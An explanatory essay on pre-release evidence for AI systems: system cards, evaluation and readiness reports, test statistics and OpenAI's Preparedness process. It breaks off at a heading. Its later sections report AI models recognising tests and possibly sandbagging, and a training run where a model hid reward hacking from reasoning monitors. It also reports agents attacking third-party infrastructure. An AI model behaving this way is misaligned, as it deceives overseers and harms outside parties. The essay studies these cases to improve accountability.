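# Release evidence for AI systems: evaluation reports, readiness reports and accountability

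## What a release is and what records it leaves

A release makes an AI system available to people outside the team that built it. Large developers such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, test a system before releasing it. This testing produces records of plans, results, arguments about risk and a decision, and usually a long public document called a system card.

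Release evidence means the records a developer makes before or at release that support or limit claims about the system. A test score is release evidence, and so is a note that the developer ran the test on an older version of the model, because the note limits what anyone can conclude from the score. Outsiders mostly want these records so that they can hold the developer accountable for its decision to release and have evidence to use if the system later does harm.

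### Models and systems

In the narrow sense, a model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Most customers use the weights only as part of a system, which also includes a system prompt (standing instructions that come before every conversation), filters on inputs and outputs, tools such as a web browser, and rules about who gets access. A developer can change the system's behaviour by changing any of these other parts, even if the weights stay the same.

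On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights as two systems, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with classifiers (programs that sort requests by topic) that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app notifies the user. Software that calls Fable 5 directly gets a refusal by default, with a reason. People using Fable 5 therefore sometimes get answers from different weights. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. On cybersecurity tasks, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 scores far higher, so a question about the new model's hacking ability has to specify which system it concerns.

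A released model's behavior also depends on its system prompt. Anthropic found in testing that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. It dealt with this largely by rewriting the system prompt for claude.ai, and left fixing the model itself to future training. A business that builds its own product on the same weights, with its own system prompt, presumably does not get that fix.

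OpenAI tests both the model and the system built on it. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests (attempts to get around a model's refusals) on the bare model, without the safeguards that customers encounter, and tests for users under 18 with the age protections switched on. Later that month, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", a new system of always-on agents that run on Astra, which was already in public use.

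### Internal deployment, preview and public release

Use inside the company, called internal deployment, normally comes first and can carry serious risk of its own. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability under its Preparedness Framework. This is OpenAI's safety framework, a published policy on which abilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards even for staff use. OpenAI therefore made Astra models pass alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within what its developer and users intend, before internal use. It then restricted the models for a period before more of its staff could use them as coding agents.

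In a limited preview, a developer gives access to a chosen group of outsiders. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company said then that broader access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. Fable 5 followed two months later. By November, organisations with beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the less restricted version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI released Astra in similar stages. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the public release, reports that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen protections, and that a small group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity functions first.

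These stages overlap, so a model can have several correct release dates. A preview already counts as a release here, because outsiders are using the system, and the evidence should exist by then. Some of it did for Mythos Preview, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model is dated April 7, two months before the public had any access.

### One release, record by record

Suppose a company named Larkfield has trained a model named Tern and wants to sell access to it. (Neither exists.)

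In March the evaluation team writes a **test plan**. Under Larkfield's safety framework, a model that can break into ordinary company networks needs extra safeguards. The team picks 40 hacking tasks, settles on ten attempts at each, and names the snapshot (one fixed version of the weights) it will test. It also commits to a threshold, which Tern crosses if it solves more than half of the tasks. Writing the plan before testing makes it harder for anyone to change the threshold after seeing the score.

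The **test runs** produce 400 **transcripts**. Each is a stored record of one run's inputs, outputs, tool use and any written reasoning. An engineer reads them and notices that in 30 runs the practice network had crashed before Tern could do anything. The team repeats those runs. Without the transcripts, the team would have counted the crashed runs as failures by the model.

The **evaluation report** records what the team tested, how, on which snapshot and with what result. Tern solved 26 of the 40 tasks, which is above the threshold, so Larkfield builds a filter for hacking requests and pays outside specialists to try to get past it. These **safeguard tests** cover the whole system rather than the model alone. The specialists find three ways through, and Larkfield closes two of them. The third, which takes an expert several days of work per attack, stays open.

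In the **readiness report**, the writers use all this evidence to argue for an action. They conclude that the filter lowers the risk enough for a public release, and they describe the third method of getting past it as residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Larkfield's head of safety then signs a one-page **decision** to release Tern to the public with the filter and to 20 vetted security firms without it. The decision also commits Larkfield to reconsidering if anyone publishes the third method.

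On release day in June, the company publishes a **system card**. In it, the company reports the result of 26 out of 40, describes the filter, and discloses that there is one known way around the filter, without giving the steps.

Larkfield then starts a **change log**. Two weeks later it corrects a mistyped score. In August, after customers complain that the filter blocks harmless questions, it loosens the filter. Real change logs also mix corrections to documents with changes to the product. Anthropic's June 11 entries for the Fable 5 card include spelling changes and corrections to mislabelled figures, alongside a notice that it had changed how one of the safeguards behaves. OpenAI's entries for Astra include revised scores on a health benchmark, because a misconfiguration had spoiled the originals.

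In October somebody uses Tern to break into a hospital supplier, and Larkfield writes an **incident report** covering what happened, when the company noticed and what it did. An investigator will want to know whether the filter that failed was the one the specialists had tested. It was a different filter, which the investigator can find out only because the August entry is dated.

| Record | When it appears | Who usually sees it |
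|---|---|---|
| Test plan | Before testing | Staff |
| Test runs and transcripts | During testing, before release | Staff; the public gets excerpts at most |
| Evaluation report | Before release | Staff in full; the public in summary |
| Safeguard tests | Before release | Staff and hired testers; the public gets results without attack details |
| Readiness report | Before release | Staff; some developers publish a version |
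| Decision | Just before release | Staff; the public learns the outcome |
| System card | At release | Everyone |
| Change log | After release | Everyone for the card; often only staff for the system |
| Incident report | After an incident | Staff first; sometimes authorities or the public |

Most records made before release stay inside the company. Even people who design public reporting formats tend to accept this for the earliest records. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) provides a common format for published test results. It leaves separate systems to record pilot runs, mid-run fixes and commitments made before a run, because public records of these are rare.

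Developers also have to keep internal records long enough for them to be useful. After taking public comments, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) agreed in general, in *AI System Documentation* (2024), that developers should keep documentation for as long as a system is in development or use, plus some number of years. One commenter wanted three extra years and another at least seven.

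### What release evidence is not

By this definition, the records in the last two rows of the table are not release evidence, because developers write them after the release. They can still provide evidence for the next release. In 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, the company's AI agents compromised a third party's systems, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI then used the hardest tasks from that test to check whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure when it could not solve its assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of the simulated runs, and Astra never did. That result is release evidence for Astra.

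Benchmark scores in marketing are harder to classify, because the same number can appear in an advertisement and in an evaluation report. A score counts as release evidence if it is backed by a record of the test. On its launch page for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that a model trained by Mythos 5 had outperformed one recently published in the journal *Science* while being 100 times smaller, and that it intended to publish the results in the coming months. Readers cannot examine that claim until Anthropic publishes the results. A chart of misaligned behaviour on the same page does qualify, because it comes with a reference to the part of the system card that describes the test.

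A safety framework is a promise that a developer makes before any particular release. OpenAI's threshold for Critical cybersecurity ability covers, among other things, a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The wording of the threshold tells nobody anything about Astra. The evidence is what OpenAI's experts saw Astra do, such as building an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a single file. How tightly results and thresholds connect in practice is open to dispute. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then judges by feel, and asks what higher score would have triggered the next biology threshold. (He agrees with the company's decision on that threshold all the same.)

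Operating logs record what the system does once people are using it. The technology news site VKTR reported that Anthropic would require 30-day retention of all traffic on its Mythos-class models, partly to catch attacks that unfold over many requests. An investigator can use such logs to learn what happened at a given time, but not what the company knew when it chose to release the system.

### Where the documents came from

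The practice of documenting AI systems in a set format is recent and began with data. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. They wrote questions for dataset makers about why the dataset exists, what it contains, how they collected it and what people should use it for. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers because they wanted makers to reflect as they worked. They did not intend datasheets for tracking versions or for proving what a dataset contains.

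Model cards applied the approach to trained models. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed records of one to two pages under nine headings, including intended use, evaluation data and caveats. They worried that a model could work well on average but badly for some people, so they asked for results by group, such as age, sex and skin type, and by combinations of these. One of their two worked examples was a model that detects smiling faces. They intended the cards mainly for people deciding whether a model suited a purpose.

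Both formats describe a finished thing, but Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, wanted documents from the process that leads up to it. They pointed out that outside auditors tend to arrive after launch and can see only a model's outputs, so they proposed that a company's own audit team work alongside development and produce documents at every stage, in a manner they called "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". One precedent they cited was the design history file that medical device makers must keep. The audit team's report could inform a decision to abandon a product, which makes it the closest precursor to the readiness report.

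System cards came into use around 2022, when Meta published one on how Instagram ranks its feed and OpenAI published one with its image generator DALL·E 2. They were meant to cover the whole product and its protections. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, in March 2023, compared an early version of the model with the version at launch, so readers could see what the safety work had changed.

The cards of 2026 are different. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the card for those models is 319 pages long. About 120 pages cover alignment, and five cover bias and election integrity, the topics closest to Mitchell and colleagues' concerns. Much of the rest covers whether the model could help somebody build a biological weapon or attack a computer network, and whether the safeguards are good enough for release. The card is therefore an evaluation report with parts of a readiness report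 mixed in. It does not contain the whole argument, because Anthropic assesses the overall danger from all its models in separate Risk Reports and uses the card to explain what a new model changes.

These documents are long, but they don't follow a common format. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found 947 different section names. Usage information alone appeared under 97 labels. The paper also found that developers often don't update the documents when the model changes. The dated change logs at the front of the Anthropic and OpenAI cards partly address this, but only for the changes those companies choose to list.

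## Evaluation reports: what makes a test result usable as evidence

Larkfield's system card for Tern gave a single hacking result, 26 of 40 tasks solved. Readers want to know whether Tern would help somebody break into a company's network. An evaluation report has to connect that score to an answer. This takes about seven steps, and a mistake at any of them can leave the score unchanged.

### From a score to a claim

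An evaluation report first has to name the harm, meaning who might do what to whom with the model's help. "Hacking" is too broad because Tern's 40 tasks concern ordinary company networks, and a reader who sees only that word may assume the result also applies to power stations or phones, which Larkfield never tested.

Testers can't carry out the harm itself, so they pick a task to stand in for it. Readers need to see enough of the task to judge how closely it resembles the harm. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 gave results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti point out that without a sample question, outsiders can't tell whether the set tests factual recall or reasoning and planning. A model that can plan could help an attacker more than one that only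 recalls facts.

A task also loses value if the answers have leaked into a model's training data. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026 with the language model of that name, compares Muse Spark with its rivals on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. Muse Spark scored 15.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 52.0. But when Meta's staff read the transcripts, the two rivals seemed to be recalling winning solutions in some of the competitions, so their scores reflect an unknown mixture of skill and memory.

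The report should also state which version was tested, including the snapshot and the safeguards that were on during the test. (Whether customers get the same snapshot is a separate problem.) Safeguards matter because a model that refuses to answer a question about viruses gets the same mark as a model that doesn't know the answer. Meta left Claude Opus 4.6 out of its comparison of chemical and biological abilities because the model refused too many questions for its score to reflect what it knew.

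A test result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out an ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing time. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported running Claude Mythos Preview ten times on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model finished all the steps in three runs and averaged 22. A tester who ran the test only once would have had roughly a 70% chance of reporting that the model couldn't complete the attack. AISI plots the number of steps completed against the amount of text each model processed, up to 100 million tokens (fragments of words), so readers can see how much effort went into each result. Weak elicitation nearly always makes a model look less dangerous than it is, so a developer can benefit from leaving these details out of a report.

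The score itself needs a statement of its uncertainty, and it needs something to compare it with. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, from June 2025, compared the model's biology and chemistry scores with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could learn that the new model was better than the old ones, but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts to the same chart. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three it was plausibly within the margin of error. (One of these comparisons is generous to Gemini, because the experts had answered a harder version of the test.)

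The last step is the conclusion, where the writers should state which results would have changed it. Larkfield did this when it set its threshold at half of the tasks before testing. Without such a statement, a developer can describe almost any score as reassuring. Mowshowitz was asking for this kind of statement when he asked what higher score would have triggered Anthropic's next biology threshold.

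### What zero failures can show

Suppose Larkfield's specialists try to get past the new filter 20 times, and it stops every attempt. The failure rate in the test is 0%, but the true rate could be higher.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 20 clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^20. A filter that lets through 5% of attacks would therefore pass this test about 36% of the time. At a true rate of 14%, the chance falls to about 5%. By convention, statisticians call 14% the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the clean result. For *n* trials without a failure, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

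| Independent trials, no failures | 95% upper bound on the true failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even 1% can be a lot. If people send a product a million harmful requests, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 harmful answers.

The table assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 20 attempts were really four attacks, each repeated five times, and the filter always responds the same way to the same attack. Then Larkfield has only four trials, and the bound is 53%. Tern's original test has a similar problem. Its 400 runs are ten attempts at each of 40 tasks, so they show how Tern does on those tasks much better than how it does on company networks in general. If the 40 tasks are a random sample of problems on such networks, 26 successes are compatible with a true rate from about 48% to 79%, which just includes Larkfield's threshold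 of half. Larkfield can still act on the result, because it fixed the rule in advance as a count of tasks, but the result doesn't quite rule out that Tern crossed the threshold by luck.

The trials also have to be representative. The bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same pool as those in the test, but real attackers look for a method that works and then share it. Three hundred failed attempts by people who each spent five minutes are little evidence of what an expert could do in a week, and Larkfield's open hole takes an expert several days. More failed attempts of that kind would lower the bound, but the filter would be no safer against that expert. So an evaluation report should state the number of trials, who the attackers were, how long they had and how varied their attempts were.

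### Comparing two scores

Comparisons between developers' reports are harder still, because developers rarely run the same test. Meta's report gives scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, of 65.4% for Muse Spark and 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both figures are meant to show how often a model succeeds on a single try. Meta explains in a footnote that the 93.0% comes from Anthropic's system card and that Anthropic used only 37 of the 40 challenges.

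The footnote lets a reader partly correct the comparison. A score of 93.0% on 37 challenges equals about 34.4 solved challenges. Claude Opus 4.6 would have scored about 86% on all 40 (34.4/40) if it had failed all three missing challenges, and about 93.5% (37.4/40) if it had solved them all. Muse Spark is therefore 21 to 28 percentage points behind. Meta used the comparison to argue that Muse Spark's hacking ability was below that of its peers, and that conclusion holds across the whole range.

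The arithmetic corrects only for the number of challenges. Anthropic and Meta each ran the test with their own prompts and tools, and a footnote can't correct for that. But only a very large difference in setup would close a 21-point gap, so the remaining doubt probably doesn't matter here.

The mismatch does matter on another test in the same table. Muse Spark scored 0% on the ten scenarios of CyScenarioBench, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 11.0% on an earlier version with 11 scenarios. GPT-5.4 solved five of those scenarios at least once, but OpenAI didn't disclose how many attempts it had, and the 11.0% is its average over all runs. If each of Muse Spark's ten scenarios counts as one trial, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, well above 11.0%. Meta again explains the mismatch in a footnote, and this time the explanation shows that readers can conclude almost nothing from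 the comparison.

Even a developer's comparison of its own models can mislead if the test is too easy. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new model o3 and its older model o1 had both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models can help with laboratory work that has gone wrong. OpenAI had used a multiple-choice version with one right answer per question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on its harder version, in which they had to find every right answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. As Reed and colleagues explain, the easier version may no longer have been hard enough to show a difference between the models. OpenAI disclosed the format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, so this was hardly concealment. Still, anyone who took the equal scores to mean that o3 was no better than o1 at this work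 was mistaken.

### What the reporting standards ask for

Several groups of researchers have turned these steps into checklists. The most detailed one for dangerous abilities is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability. It was written after consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the comparison point, and the interpretation. Some criteria cover information that a scientific paper would not normally contain, including how long developers had to interpret the results before deployment, whether anyone involved disagreed about what the results meant, and how well the developers expect models to perform in the near future.

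If some details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The developer can then keep a dangerous question secret and still satisfy the criterion.

Reed and colleagues scored three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, marking every applicable criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. All three authors then settled disagreements together and sent the results to the companies for comment. The best-documented test in OpenAI's report at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Anthropic's best and 5 of 19 for Google's. The best practices were scattered across the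 reports. Of the 23 criteria tallied, 16 were each at least partly satisfied in at least one report. For the virology test, Google printed confidence intervals but left out the human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic printed the human scores but left out confidence intervals.

No report met the remaining seven criteria. The missing items included a sample question, a full account of the elicitation, and a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Readers most need the last two, because without them it's hard to tell whether the model couldn't do the task or the testers gave up early, and impossible to tell whether the developer would have accepted an unfavorable result.

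The scoring has some weaknesses. All three scorers had helped write STREAM, the companies had published their reports before the standard existed, and the sample was only three reports, all now well over a year old. Reed and colleagues also chose companies that were already among the most open, so the rest of the industry was presumably doing worse. They thought reports were becoming more detailed over time. Repeating the scoring on the long system cards of 2026 would be worthwhile.

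STREAM focuses on the test itself, while Audit Cards focus on the people who ran it. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 papers and interviewed ten experts for *Audit Cards*, which lists six things to report: who the evaluators are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. *Audit Cards* also recommends that writers give their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout. One useful recommendation is to state what would make the result obsolete, such as further training of the model.

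They then scored 20 reports by developers and outside evaluators on leading models from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. The average over all items was 0.86. Scores were highest for disclosure of limitations (1.30), followed by what the evaluators had tested (1.25) and how (1.15). Access and resources averaged 0.35. The item on who chose and paid the evaluators averaged 0.15, because three reports scored 1 and the rest scored 0. Scores also varied within companies, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44.

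Both scoring exercises measured disclosure. A developer could get top marks on STREAM for a perfect description of a useless test, and Staufer and colleagues would have given a full score to a report whose writers explained that nobody had reviewed it. The checklists also don't verify the reported numbers. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars as a warning of what can happen to safety evidence. A completed checklist would not have exposed the manipulation, but it would have given outsiders a clearer description of the test, making it easier to repeat the test and catch false results.

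In Evaluation Cards (June 2026), Reuel and colleagues try to find out how often such repetition is possible. They collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and used software to flag missing information. Each score gets a full path, from the family of benchmarks down to the exact subset and scoring rule. For example, the path shows that a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" comes from the advanced part of a particular 500-problem version. The software then checks whether readers could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result and whether it's comparable with other reports of the same thing.

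For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum output length or the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Reuel and colleagues also found 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider had both tested the same model on the same benchmark. On average, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' records contained none. Some of the missing information may have been in the original documents and been lost when the results were added to the collection, which draws heavily on leaderboards and automatic converters. It is harder to explain the gap between developers and outsiders this way, although the gap could partly reflect which sources each group uses.

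Scores for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs came from a single party. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences are just noise, because the software doesn't account for chance variation. But a reader with only one source can't see either the noise or the real disagreement.

### A result with its conditions

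AISI's report of December 1, 2026 presents a dangerous result along with the conditions of the test. The institute built a new simulated company network, Zero Energy, and tested three OpenAI models on it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The choice of task makes this stronger evidence than the institute's earlier results. In its older simulations, the builders had planted a weakness for the models to find, so success partly showed that a model could solve a puzzle with a known solution. Zero Energy has no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the network took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and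 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison model, show that the network was not simply easy.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's count is 11 because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its 12th run. If AISI had silently dropped that run, readers would have had to take the perfect record on trust. Because they know about it, they can count it as a failure and still get 11 successes out of 12. By the same arithmetic as before, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes out of 12 put the lower bound on its true success rate at about 78% under the conditions of this test.

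AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests in its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That is the right choice for measuring what a model can do, but the result doesn't describe what a member of the public could get from ChatGPT. AISI put this caveat in the report's abstract and again near the top of its blog post, where journalists would find it.

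Nobody was defending the network. AISI has written that its simulations lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that models aren't penalized for setting off alerts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would have given a real security team some time to notice and react. In this respect, the test probably overstates how well the model would do against a company with a well-staffed security team.

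Finally, a setup error gave the model a head start. This is the hardest condition to allow for, because the successful runs don't show whether the model could have completed the skipped part by itself. Only repeating the test without the error would settle that. The 12 runs do support the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, from that starting point and with nobody resisting, can get through the rest of a hardened network nearly every time without human help.

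AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its Critical threshold. "Support" seems about the right word, because the threshold concerns many well-defended real systems and the test used one simulated system without defenders.

Press coverage included some of the test conditions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the missing safeguards, the missing security team and the setup error in its opening paragraph. The "five hours" in Constantin's headline, however, describes only the fastest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The median run took almost three times as long and cost $168. Constantin's article gives both figures, but many people will have seen only the headline.

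### Models that recognise a test

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests and run cleaner during them. A language model can do something similar without being programmed to, because its training data includes a great deal about AI testing and it can recognize an artificial scenario. If it then behaves better than usual, or does worse on purpose (which researchers call sandbagging), the score is poor evidence of how it will behave in use.

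Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, examined Muse Spark and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. Meta published this finding in the abstract of its own report. Meta also looked for effects on behaviour and found them in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous abilities or influenced the decision to launch. They mostly involved outside tests whose materials are public, which Meta suggests may have contributed to the effects. On Meta's internal tests of dangerous abilities, Muse Spark almost never wrote that it might be in a test, and Meta did not find enough evidence to conclude that it was sandbagging.

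A model's awareness that it is being tested casts doubt on some results more than others. In tests of ability, it casts doubt on low scores, because a model that recognises the test may have a reason to do badly. It doesn't cast doubt on GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes, because a model that breaks into a network must be able to do so. In tests of behaviour, awareness mainly casts doubt on clean results, since the model may have behaved well only because it noticed the test. A model that tries to avoid being switched off has at least shown that it can act that way, although it may have taken the scenario for a game. Awareness could therefore undermine Muse Spark's low hacking scores and its good scores for honesty. Its poor score for misbehaviour as an agent (47.7) is more robust, and the scores of 0.0 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same measure are open to more doubt than they appear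 to be.

Meta's follow-up is reassuring but limited, because it relies heavily on what the model writes, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When Meta prompted models to measure their awareness of being tested, Muse Spark scored 42.9, GPT-5.4 scored 43.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.4. The model that talks about being tested is therefore not necessarily the best at recognising a test. Meta acknowledges in a footnote that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that tests of behaviour alone cannot rule this out.

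A developer can still report the rate of test awareness beside each score, so that readers know which results to discount. It can also compare the runs in which the model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't, though this comparison is unreliable because the two groups may differ in other ways. A better method is to remove whatever gives the test away, run the test again and report whether the score changes. Developers can also keep their test materials private, though this conflicts with STREAM's request for sample questions. Reed and colleagues think that a single published example carries much less risk than a whole published test, and publishing one seems a reasonable compromise. None of these measures can establish that a model which never mentions the test hasn't noticed it.

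For now, a model's written reasoning is often the best evidence of what it has noticed. In October 2026 Google published facts that make this kind of evidence, including Google's own, look weaker. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as to its work. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by tampering with the check instead of solving the problem.

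Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without the error, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause.

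If the model hacks 100 times at the start of the run, it mentions about 89 of those hacks and hides 11. If the 26% rise applies to the same count, it hacks 126 times at the end, mentioning about 80 and hiding 46. Someone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning would see about a tenth fewer hacks, even though the actual number had risen by about a quarter, and might well report an improvement.

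Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The finding also matters for every result that depends on reading a model's reasoning, including results on how rarely a model mentions that it is being tested. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls what its reasoning shows better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not exist. Google could have left out the failed run, and few outsiders would have known. Because it published the numbers and the comparison run, readers have some evidence for how much less to trust its reassuring results, although one small run isn't enough to settle this for Gemini 4 Argon itself.

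## Readiness reports: the case for a release decision

Even perfectly reliable test results don't settle whether a developer should release a system. Suppose a second imaginary company, Osmond, has a model that matches Tern exactly. It solves 26 of the same 40 hacking tasks and has the same filter, including the hole that takes an expert several days to exploit. Larkfield runs Tern on its own servers, so it can watch for attacks, ban accounts and switch the model off. Osmond plans to let anyone download the weights. People who download them can run the model without the filter, and Osmond can never recall them. Larkfield can reasonably release Tern, but Osmond should probably not release its weights, even though the two evaluation reports are the same.

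They might disagree in a way that further tests couldn't resolve, even if both kept the weights private. Say each company expects attackers to exploit the hole about twice a year and do $1 million of damage each time, and expects security firms to prevent $10 million of damage with the model's help. Larkfield thinks this is a good trade. Osmond could answer that the victims of the attacks aren't the security firms' customers, and that it has no right to make the trade on the victims' behalf.

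A readiness report has to supply what the results leave out, starting with the threshold its writers are applying and their argument that the safeguards are enough for the planned release. They describe the residual risk concretely enough for someone to object to it, so "two successful attacks a year" is much better than "some risk remains". They attach conditions, such as Larkfield's commitment to reconsider if anyone publishes the third way around its filter. If an engineer wanted to fix that weakness before launch, the writers record the objection and the reason for overruling it, because an investigator will later want to know whether anyone had warned the company. Finally, a named person who has the authority to refuse the release signs the decision.

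### OpenAI's Capabilities and Safeguards Reports

OpenAI splits this work between two internal documents. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the process starts with any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold and whose risks no existing report covers. This includes a powerful agent that only staff will use, and an old model whose deployment conditions change a lot, for example because OpenAI is about to publish the weights.

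OpenAI staff first run automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. They compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive" such as a laboratory study. It also considers how sound the tests were, so a score above the preset level doesn't automatically mean the model has crossed the threshold.

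Staff write a Safeguards Report for a model that has crossed a threshold. They list the ways the deployment could lead to severe harm, match each one to safeguards, report how well those safeguards work, and assess the residual risk. OpenAI used to re-run its ability tests with the safeguards on, but now calls that approach flawed, because a model can refuse every test question and still answer when someone rephrases one.

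The advisory group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stricter conditions. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. A board committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board itself can reverse the decision.

This process provides for nearly everything a readiness report needs, but the advisers have little independence. Leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms, and can make decisions without consulting the group. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. The framework has no rule about recording a minority view.

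The standard for release is also loose. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI does not quantify "sufficiently". It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A break-in at one hospital supplier falls far below that threshold. OpenAI has other protections against smaller harms, but a finding that a model is safe enough under this framework covers only very large disasters.

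Other companies' releases can also affect the decision. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. This is partly reasonable, because refusing to help an attacker achieves little if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But it also means the least careful company can lead others to weaken their safeguards somewhat.

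All of this requires people to do the assessments. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### How close this comes to a safety case

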